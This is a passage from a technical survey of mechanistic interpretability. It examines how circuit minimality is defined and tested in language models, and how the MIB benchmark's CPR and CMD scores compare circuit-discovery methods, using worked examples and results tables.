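| Layer 0, head 1 | Duplicate Token | The other two in its class | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37% |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative Name Mover | The other one in its class | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name Mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 4.07 | 3.83 | 0.24 | 7% |
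| Layer 9, head 6 | Name Mover | The other two in its class | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Layer 9, head 0 | Backup Name Mover | The other 12 name movers of all kinds | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

The last two rows are weak evidence that those heads belong in the circuit. A Name Mover is supposed to increase the logit difference, but removing head 6 in layer 9 raises it. Because the score uses the absolute value of the change, this still counts as a sign of importance. The researchers had already removed nearly half the circuit before testing head 0 in layer 9, and what remained gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one.

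The intact circuit's logit difference in this experiment is 2.62, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10. The gap of 0.48 is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads. Values from the same experiment should be easier to compare than values from different ones, but a score of 0.04 still means little without an error estimate.

### Who chooses K

Each head has 2^25 (about 34 million) possible sets K, and the analyst needs only one that works. In a badly damaged circuit, even a head unrelated to the task might shift the output a little. To interpret a score of 1%, a reader would need to know how high an unrelated head could score after an equally thorough search.

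*Slaying the Hydra* describes an alternative sampling method that removes many random sets of components from the model. It compares the average damage from removing sets that include a given component with the average from removing sets of the same size that don't. Matching the sizes matters because removing more components tends to do more damage, whichever components they are.

Suppose A and B are duplicates, D does nothing, and the logit difference falls from 4 to 0 only if both A and B are missing. Of the three possible pairs, removing {A, B} lowers the logit difference by 4, while removing {A, D} or {B, D} doesn't change it. Removing a pair that includes A lowers it by 2 on average, and removing the pair without A lowers it by 0, so A scores 2 − 0 = 2, as does B. D scores 0 − 4 = −4. The method ranks the duplicates above the useless component without requiring a choice of K, but D's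 score isn't zero, so only the ranking is meaningful. The method also needs many runs for each component, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

A component can look useless on its own even if no other component duplicates it, because the behaviour may be spread over many components with small effects. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in turn while the model labelled sentences from examples, and no removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. They then took the 24 heads that ranked as suppressing the answer most in these tests and removed them all at once. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. An average effect of 0.08 nats per head would add up to about 1.90, so backup heads aren't needed to explain the result.

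Gao and Gao conclude that no single head of this kind is necessary, and they describe groups of heads instead of a minimal circuit. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues' criterion is easier to meet, because it allows removing other heads first, but they did not run that test.

### Comparing real edges with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supply the comparison that the 1% figure lacks. They ask whether removing an edge from the circuit has more effect than removing an edge they added at random. The test works as follows:

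1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure how much the task score changes on each prompt. The average of the absolute changes is the edge's effect.
2. Take a random walk through the full model from input to output, and add this path to the circuit. The path must contain at least one edge that the circuit lacks. The result is an inflated circuit.
3. Remove one of the new edges, chosen at random, from the inflated circuit and measure its effect in the same way.
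4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new paths to build up a reference distribution, which represents the effects to expect from unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 edges for IOI and Greater-Than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.
5. Count how many of these reference effects are smaller than the real edge's effect, and use a binomial test to turn the count into a p-value.
6. Test the other edges in the same way. Divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges tested, because with many tests some edges would otherwise look unnecessary by chance. This is the Bonferroni correction.

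The null hypothesis is that the edge matters, meaning that its effect exceeds more than 90% of the effects in the reference distribution. If there is strong evidence against this, Shi and colleagues reject the hypothesis and call the edge unnecessary. The circuit fails if even one edge is unnecessary.

For example, if a circuit has 100 edges and the reference distribution has 1,000 effects, the corrected significance level is 0.0005. An edge whose effect is larger than 880 of the reference effects has a p-value of about 0.02, so it is kept. An edge whose effect is larger than 850 of them has a p-value far below 0.0005, so it counts as unnecessary, even though its effect is larger than that of 85% of the random edges.

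The test treats each edge as needed unless there is enough evidence against it, so an edge that passes may not be needed. Edges are more likely to pass when the reference sample is smaller. The correction also makes it harder to reject any particular edge in a large circuit.

The result also depends on the random paths being unnecessary. If the circuit is incomplete, some of these paths could supply part of what is missing, and removing their edges would have a real effect. If this happened often enough, the standard would rise and useful edges could fail. If random edges have almost no effect, an edge in the circuit can pass with an effect too small to matter.

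### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues ran this test and four others on six circuits. Two were the known circuits of models built with Tracr. The other four were the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits and an induction circuit from a two-layer transformer. The induction circuit continues repeated text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

Two of the additional tests are as strict as the minimality test. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance across prompts is statistically independent of the full model's. A circuit passes each of the three tests if the researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis.

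| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | None, identical by design | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Reported both ways |

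Shi and colleagues list the Docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but in an appendix they report that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass the test. Fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the reference distribution. They also found that removing some Docstring edges did not affect faithfulness. They explain that the reference effects are all close to zero, in which case trivial edges can pass.

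The induction circuit may have passed the minimality test partly because of how it was found. It comes from Conmy and colleagues, whose ACDC method already discards edges that have little effect when removed one at a time.

The equivalence test does not measure the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit fails if it scores slightly below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half. The failures in the table therefore show that the circuits usually do worse than the model, but not by how much.

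The remaining two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size is still likely to lack something essential. If a task needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, all 50 are present only about 0.5% of the time.

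A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four non-Tracr circuits passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit being tested, but the Docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit even did more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation.

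Finally, Shi and colleagues removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects. The Greater-Than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. This is stronger evidence of surplus edges than removing them one at a time, because two edges may each be dispensable only while the other is present. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative heads.

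### Duplicates are required by one criterion and rejected by another

Cumulative removal shows which edges a circuit can lose while remaining faithful, but not whether it would remain complete without them. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to the eight backup heads, which a complete circuit must include.

The conflict is clearest with exact duplicates. Suppose again that A and B each suffice to produce a logit difference of 4:

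| Circuit | Highest incompleteness score | Effect of removing A alone | Highest minimality score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose components A and B are duplicates, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one component at a time makes both look unnecessary in the complete circuit, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. This test therefore favours a circuit with only A, which is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' minimality score instead measures the effect of removing a component after a set K of other components has been removed. K can include the other duplicate, so the circuit with both A and B counts as complete and minimal. The drawback is that the score depends on K, which researchers are free to choose.

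The inflated-circuit test doesn't remove any other components before testing one, so it counts duplicates as unnecessary. If a model contains exact duplicates A and B, no circuit can pass all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. A circuit with only A fails the independence test, because B still performs the task after A is removed, and a circuit with both fails the minimality test. Failing the minimality test can therefore mean that the model has redundant components or that the circuit includes irrelevant ones.

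Chen and colleagues also keep all the duplicates, and use OR labels to show that any one of them would be enough. But they don't test whether each edge is needed. Instead of a minimality score, they report sparsity, which is based on the share of the model's edges in the circuit. Stronger definitions of minimality, such as those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), also cover removing several parts at once.

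### When minimality is only a count

Other researchers call a circuit's size its minimality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Wang and colleagues' criteria but defines minimality as |C|/|E|, the number of edges in the circuit divided by the number in the full model. *MechRL* uses the number of edges, |C|. Both measures are easy to compute and useful for comparing equally faithful circuits on the same model, but neither shows whether any particular edge is needed.

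Two circuits of the same size can differ in faithfulness. In a model that adds the outputs of Chen and colleagues' two-input AND gate and two-input OR gate, a circuit that omits one OR input is as small as one that omits one AND input, but only the circuit that omits the OR input is faithful.

The two counts can also rank circuits differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for copying a sequence contain on average 9.1% of the edges in Pythia-1b and 4.4% in Pythia-410m, so the Pythia-410m circuits are about twice as minimal by percentage. But Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads, and therefore only 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 in Pythia-410m. By number of edges, the Pythia-1b circuits are more minimal, with about 910 edges compared with about 3,550.

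Removing a whole circuit at once can't show whether each component is needed, because the behaviour disappears if the circuit contains the essential edges, even if it also contains hundreds of useless ones. *MechRL* reports a 1,175-edge circuit for a simple syllogism task in GPT-2 small, with a faithfulness of 0.83. Removing it almost eliminated the behaviour. After the model was briefly trained further on the task, the same search method found a circuit with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92. The first circuit had passed the necessity check even though it was four times as large and less faithful.

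## From removing one part to finding the smallest circuit

A circuit may break whenever it loses any one of its parts and still be larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February 2026, separates four claims that researchers could make when they call a circuit minimal. All four assume a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, such as a limit on the KL divergence from the full model. A circuit that passes the test is valid, and a valid circuit is

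- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it invalid;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it invalid;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it invalid;
- cardinally minimal if no valid circuit in the model has fewer components.

A circuit that meets one of these conditions also meets those listed above it. Wang and colleagues' minimality score doesn't fit into this order, because a circuit made of two duplicate parts can pass their test without even being quasi-minimal.

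### Three components that each look essential

The paper illustrates the definitions with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines the components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Computes | Inputs 0,0 | Inputs 0,1 | Inputs 1,0 | Inputs 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ and v₃, each | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
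| v₄ and v₅, each | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full model | XOR of all six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Since v₆ is always 0, the full model's output is v₁. A removed component counts as 0. A circuit is valid if it gives the full model's output on all four inputs.

| Circuit | Output on the four inputs | Valid? | Strongest claim that holds |
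|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Quasi-minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Locally minimal |
| v₁, v₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| v₁, v₃ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| v₂, v₃ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | None |
| v₂, v₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Subset-minimal |
| v₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | No | None |
| v₄ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| v₁ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Cardinally minimal |

In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, every component looks essential when removed alone. On the inputs 1,0, for example, the three values are 0, 1 and 1, which combine to 0. Removing v₃ leaves 0 and 1, which combine to 1, the wrong answer. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves the 0 from v₁, which is right, because v₂ and v₃ are needed only to cancel each other.

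The pair v₂ and v₄ has no such surplus, since neither works alone, but it is still twice the size of the smallest valid circuit. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. Removing any one of the five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.) Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are valid. Five of those are subset-minimal, with no component common to all five: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

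Ordinary neural networks can contain the same pattern. The paper gives an example whose output for positive x is x − x + x, with a separate component for each term. Removing any one term changes the output to 0 or 2x, but removing the first two together leaves it at x. In a language model, a name mover and a negative head could cancel each other in a similar way.

### What each search can guarantee

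A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with the least computation. It puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is valid, the search removes more components, and otherwise it removes fewer, until it finds one whose removal turns a valid circuit invalid. A greedy search instead tests each component once and permanently removes it if the circuit stays valid without it, much as ACDC does. Repeating the greedy pass until it removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

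| Search | Guarantee | Faithfulness tests for n components | Tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Subset-minimal, if adding parts never makes a valid circuit invalid | n | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |

The single greedy pass depends on a condition called monotonicity, which means that putting removed components back into a valid circuit keeps it valid. Under this condition, if a group of components can be removed without making the circuit invalid, putting all but one of them back also leaves a valid circuit, so that one could have been removed by itself. A circuit with no removable component therefore has no removable group.

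The XOR network breaks this rule, because v₁ is valid but adding v₂ makes it invalid. Shi and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit show that ordinary faithfulness scores can break it too.

To find a cardinally minimal circuit, the paper looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the full model fail the test. Under monotonicity, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set of components that meets this condition is the smallest valid circuit.

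The earlier model needs S and at least one of A and B. Testing single components finds the blocking set {S}, so a valid circuit needs at least one component. S alone fails, so the search moves on to pairs and finds {A, B}. The smallest collections with at least one member of each blocking set are {S, A} and {S, B}. Both are valid, so the minimum size is two. A search that stops early still gives a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit.

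### What "provable" covers

The paper tests circuits with verification software, which computes bounds on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs, whereas an ordinary faithfulness test runs a circuit on sample inputs. Its main minimality experiment uses a network of 34 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. A circuit is valid if its logit for the correct digit stays within 2 of the full model's for every input that differs from a given image by at most 0.01 in each pixel value. This must hold for all values the ablated neurons could have when the input is within 0.012 of the same image.

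The guarantee therefore covers tiny variations of one image, not digits in general. The ablation is also mild, because neurons given values from near copies of an image can still carry information about which digit it shows. That may be why the empty circuit passed the test in one case, which the researchers excluded.

The paper proves that this test is monotonic under two conditions. The range for the ablated neurons must include the range for the inputs, which it does here. Any mixture of neuron values from different inputs in the range must also be one that a single input could produce. This second condition is demanding, and the paper reports no check that the digit network meets it. If the network does not meet it, a valid circuit could be smaller than the supposed lower bound.

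The researchers ran the search on 50 images and limited blocking sets to at most three neurons, which leaves up to 6,579 sets to test for each image. No valid circuit was smaller than the bound, and some circuits from the greedy pass matched it. Those circuits are cardinally minimal if the test is monotonic.

In a separate experiment with zero ablation, a greedy search that checked three sample images took 0.3 seconds and kept 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of these circuits stayed faithful throughout a range of 0.01 around the images. Searching with the verifier guaranteed faithfulness throughout that range, but took about ten minutes and kept an average of 15.8 neurons. Widening the range to 0.05 raised the average to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The size of a minimal circuit thus depends heavily on how strict the faithfulness test is.

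The paper studies four image networks, each with between 8 and 72 components at the level it analyzes. It describes transformers as a remaining challenge for verification software.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Faster verification would shorten each test, but the number of tests would still be a problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how the difficulty of circuit searches grows with network size. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component.

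One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the model's output on a single input. Many variants are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Some of the other problems they studied are even harder. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough. For many of these problems, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong.

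Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception. Adolfi and colleagues introduced them and the binary search that finds them. Such a circuit contains one neuron whose removal is known to break it, and an unknown number of superfluous neurons. It is easy to find partly because the definition requires so little.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Finding the smallest collection that includes at least one member of every blocking set is also NP-hard, yet modern solvers often handle it well.

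### Testing every subset

If a circuit is small enough, a researcher can test all its subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes this possible by retraining models so that their circuits shrink. Each round ranks the remaining edges by EAP-IG and ablates the weakest, initially the bottom 30%. It then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. The method keeps the cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than 0.05 and the model's predictions on other text stay nearly as good. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

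The study covered four tasks and eight language models, with three runs for each combination, giving 96 circuits. Nineteen of these were small enough to enumerate every mask, meaning every choice of which edges to keep. There were 5,952 masks in total, of which 4,096 (2¹²) came from a single 12-edge circuit.

Eleven of the 19 circuits had no smaller faithful subset. Senthil Kumar calls them "exactly minimal", which corresponds to subset-minimal. These circuits had a median of 3 edges, compared with 6.5 for the eight circuits with removable edges. Seven of those eight could lose only one to three edges, but the 12-edge circuit contained a faithful subset of 3. Task accuracy often stays flat as edges are removed, so it gives little indication of how close the search is to the minimum.

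These tests check every subset of a circuit, but on only 200 prompts, whereas verification covers every input in a range. They also leave out edges that the search had discarded, so they can't establish cardinal minimality. Establishing it for a 3-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B would mean ruling out about 6.3 million sets of one or two edges from the full graph of 3,537 edges. The sample is also narrow, because 17 of the 19 circuits come from two Gemma 3 models and none comes from the subject-verb agreement task.

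All these results come from retrained models. At the same accuracy, the smallest comparable circuit in a model that had not been retrained had 68 edges, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets. Without retraining, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of 32 model-task combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. A 3-edge circuit in a retrained model is therefore no evidence that the original model performs the task with 3 edges.

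Across all 96 runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. Its edges were usually among those that EAP-IG ranked highly in the original. But the adapter changes weights throughout the network and adds computation inside heads and MLP blocks that the edge count doesn't include, so the same edges may have different functions in the two models.

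### A circuit in which no single edge matters

Most of the condensed circuits were too large for exhaustive tests, so Senthil Kumar also removed edges one at a time and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. In circuits of up to 8 edges, the median share of such edges was 100%. In the largest docstring circuit, which has about 1,900 edges in Qwen3-0.6B, no single removal lowered accuracy by that much. By the definitions above, a circuit with no essential component isn't even quasi-minimal.

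The circuit as a whole can still be essential. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rivals is −4 when all 100 edges carry corrupted values, and each intact edge adds 0.1. Removing any one edge lowers the lead from 6 to 5.9, and the answer stays correct. Removing all 100 lowers it to −4, and the answer is wrong. Any 41 edges are enough to give a positive lead, so 59 are surplus, but no particular edge is necessary, and each one adds to the lead.

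Removing whole docstring circuits lowered median accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.97. Accuracy fell below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers because the corrupted values favour a wrong answer.

The largest circuit probably contains many surplus edges. On the docstring task, pruning usually stopped because the model was getting worse at other text, while its accuracy on the task was still perfect. EAP-IG found a circuit of only 798 edges in the unaltered Qwen3-0.6B. A few edges may also matter individually, because the study tested only a sample of 120 edges for some circuits. If 1% of the edges were essential, such a sample would miss all of them about 30% of the time.

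Removing edges in pairs can reveal some of what single removals miss. Senthil Kumar did this for 48 of the smaller circuits, and every one contained edges whose effects depended on each other. In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing a pair of duplicates would do more damage than the sum. A smaller joint effect is typical of two edges in the same chain, where removing either one breaks the chain, but it can also come from edges that cancel, like v₂ and v₃ in the XOR network.

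## Measuring faithfulness across circuit sizes

Testing every subset is practical only for circuits of about a dozen edges. For larger circuits, researchers usually score every edge and then choose how many of the top-ranked edges to keep. The circuit's faithfulness then depends on this cutoff as well as on the scoring method.

Suppose methods A and B each rank a model's edges. With the top 1% of edges, A's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.6 and B's has 0. With the top 20%, A's has 0.8 and B's has 1. Which method scores better therefore depends on the circuit size used for the test. Comparing how many edges each method needs to reach a fixed faithfulness has the same problem, because A may need fewer edges to reach 0.8 while B needs fewer to reach 0.95.

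To compare the methods fairly, a researcher can keep the top 0.1% of edges in each method's ranking, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model. These circuits are nested, meaning each one contains all the smaller ones. Plotting their faithfulness against their size gives the faithfulness curve. Some methods instead build a separate circuit for each size, and these circuits need not be nested.

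### CPR and CMD

The MIB benchmark condenses the curve into two numbers. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges and f is its normalized faithfulness, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so its ideal value is 0.

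Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help with the task, and CMD for finding circuits that reproduce the model's behavior, including its failures. For example, leaving the negative heads out of an IOI circuit can improve CPR but worsen CMD.

The two aims also call for different rankings of the edges. Suppose four edges add 5, 3, 1 and −4 to the logit difference, for a total of 5, and the empty circuit is at 0. Adding them in order of signed score gives circuits with a faithfulness of 1, 1.6, 1.8 and 1. Adding them in order of absolute size puts the −4 second and gives 1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The signed order has the larger area under its curve, but the absolute order keeps faithfulness closer to 1, with a total distance from 1 of 1.0 instead of 1.4.

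### How much each size counts

MIB approximates the integrals from ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath:

CPR ≈ Σ (k_{i+1} − k_i) · (f_i + f_{i+1}) / 2

Each size therefore has a weight equal to half the distance between its neighbours, or half the distance to its only neighbour at either end. CMD applies the same weights to |1 − f|. The table gives both scores for four invented rankings. A and B are the methods above, C overshoots a faithfulness of 1, and D recovers nothing until the circuit includes the whole model.

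| Edges kept | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
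| **CPR** | | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| **CMD** | | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

D gets a CPR of 0.25 without recovering any of the behaviour at 50% of the edges or fewer, because the straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% encloses a triangle of that area. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a random ranking gets about the same score. MIB's random baselines have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, close to D's 0.75, because even half of a model's edges, chosen at random, recover almost none of the behaviour. If all of the improvement over D came from the 50% size, a baseline of 0.68 would correspond to a faithfulness of about 0.17 at that size.

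B beats A on both scores, although A's circuit is much better at every size from 0.2% to 5%. The interval from 0.1% to 10% covers only about a tenth of the horizontal axis, so finding a good small circuit raises a method's score very little. The 50% circuit has more weight in the scores than all the smaller ones combined. It is also the only circuit measured in the upper half of the range, because the full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition.

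Very low CMD scores are hard to tell apart for the same reason. A ranking that recovers nothing up to 1% of the edges and matches the model perfectly from 2% onwards has a CMD of 0.014. If it recovers nothing until 5%, its CMD is still only 0.034. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges and 5% is about 1,625, so a CMD of 0.03 doesn't show that a method can find a circuit small enough to study by hand.

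### Putting nodes, edges and neurons on one scale

Some methods rank whole nodes or single neurons instead of edges. To compare their sizes, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over all edges (u, v) in the circuit

N_u is the set of neurons in node u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit, where a neuron is any single dimension of a node's output vector. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping a quarter of its neurons counts as keeping a quarter of each of those edges. Dividing the resulting edge count, |C|, by the number of edges in the full model gives the circuit's size as a share of the model.

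In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 has 76 outgoing edges. Keeping the whole head adds 76 edges to the circuit's size, and keeping 192 of its 768 output dimensions counts as 19 edges. If an edge-level circuit uses only the head's connection to the final logits, that adds 1 edge.

Early nodes add far more edges to a circuit than late ones because they feed more of the network. A head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in layer 11 has two. The input embedding has 445, which is 1.4% of the model's 32,491 edges, so by this count no node-level circuit with 1% or less of the edges can include it.

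Node-level methods are therefore at a disadvantage, since much of their budget goes to connections the task may not use. Mueller and colleagues found that edge-level circuits generally did better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, edge attribution patching has a CPR of 1.20, while its node-level counterpart has 0.28, hardly more than D's 0.25. Some CPR results are exceptions, such as those for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where the node-level version of EAP-IG scores 1.87 and the edge-level version 1.05. A CPR above 1 is possible only if some of the circuits overshoot, so the higher score doesn't show that the node-level circuits match the model better.

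Arora and colleagues use a different scale in their MIB comparison, defining each circuit size as a percentage of the components being ranked, rounded down to a whole number. GPT-2 small has 157 such nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the input), so the 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% circuits are all empty and the 1% circuit contains a single node. On this scale, an early head counts the same as a late one.

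### The MIB comparison

MIB's circuit track pairs four language models with four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and ARC's school science questions, which are split into Easy and Challenge sets. A fifth model was specially trained to contain a known circuit. The benchmark uses a language model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would explain little.

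Each task has separate prompts for finding circuits, tuning methods and testing. It has a public test set and a hidden one, and researchers have to upload their circuits to a leaderboard to be scored on the hidden set. For IOI, the hidden set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Researchers can submit either one file of edge scores, from which the benchmark builds the circuits, or a separate circuit for each of the nine sizes below 100%.

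*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CMD scores for the main baselines. EAP-IG has two versions, one that averages gradients while varying the input embeddings and one that does so while varying the intermediate activations. All three methods in the table use values from the corrupted prompt when searching for circuits.

| Task and model | Random | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
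|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
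| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| **Average** | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average, but its lead over plain EAP depends on one row, IOI in Qwen. Without that row, plain EAP would average 0.068 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.073. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs on four rows and loses on three, and its worse (higher) average comes from the two ARC tests in Llama. The MCQA rows are less certain than the others because each MCQA test set has only 50 prompts, compared with 1,000 for IOI.

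The table more strongly supports the broader conclusion that all three methods are far better than chance. Mueller and colleagues also report good results for UGS, which learns a mask instead of estimating the effect of each edge.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching beats the methods that approximate it, with a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen, its CMD is 0.49, worse than the 0.15 for EAP and the 0.01 to 0.02 for the two EAP-IG methods. CPR shows the same pattern. Exact patching scores 2.30 in GPT-2 small, above every other baseline, but 1.21 in Qwen, where both EAP-IG methods score 1.63.

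A likely reason is that exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact, so it can underrate edges that have backups. EAP-IG's averaged gradients may capture effects that appear only when much of the model is already corrupted. This would explain how an approximation can rank edges better than the exact measurement, but not why Qwen is affected so much more than GPT-2 small.

A circuit's score also depends on the replacement values used in the search. MIB always tests circuits with values from the corrupted prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with those same values, 0.29 when it searches with means, and 0.30 with Li and Janson's optimal constants. Part of a method's score may therefore reflect whether its search uses the same kind of replacement values as the test. The differences are much smaller for Qwen, where the corresponding figures are 0.15,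 0.18 and 0.16.

CPR and CMD can also come from different circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. If both scores came from the same faithfulness curve, CPR could differ from 1 by at most the CMD, because CMD adds up every distance from 1 while CPR lets distances above and below 1 cancel. The two scores must therefore come from different sets of circuits, so a method that scores well on both has not necessarily found any circuit that does well on both.

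### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

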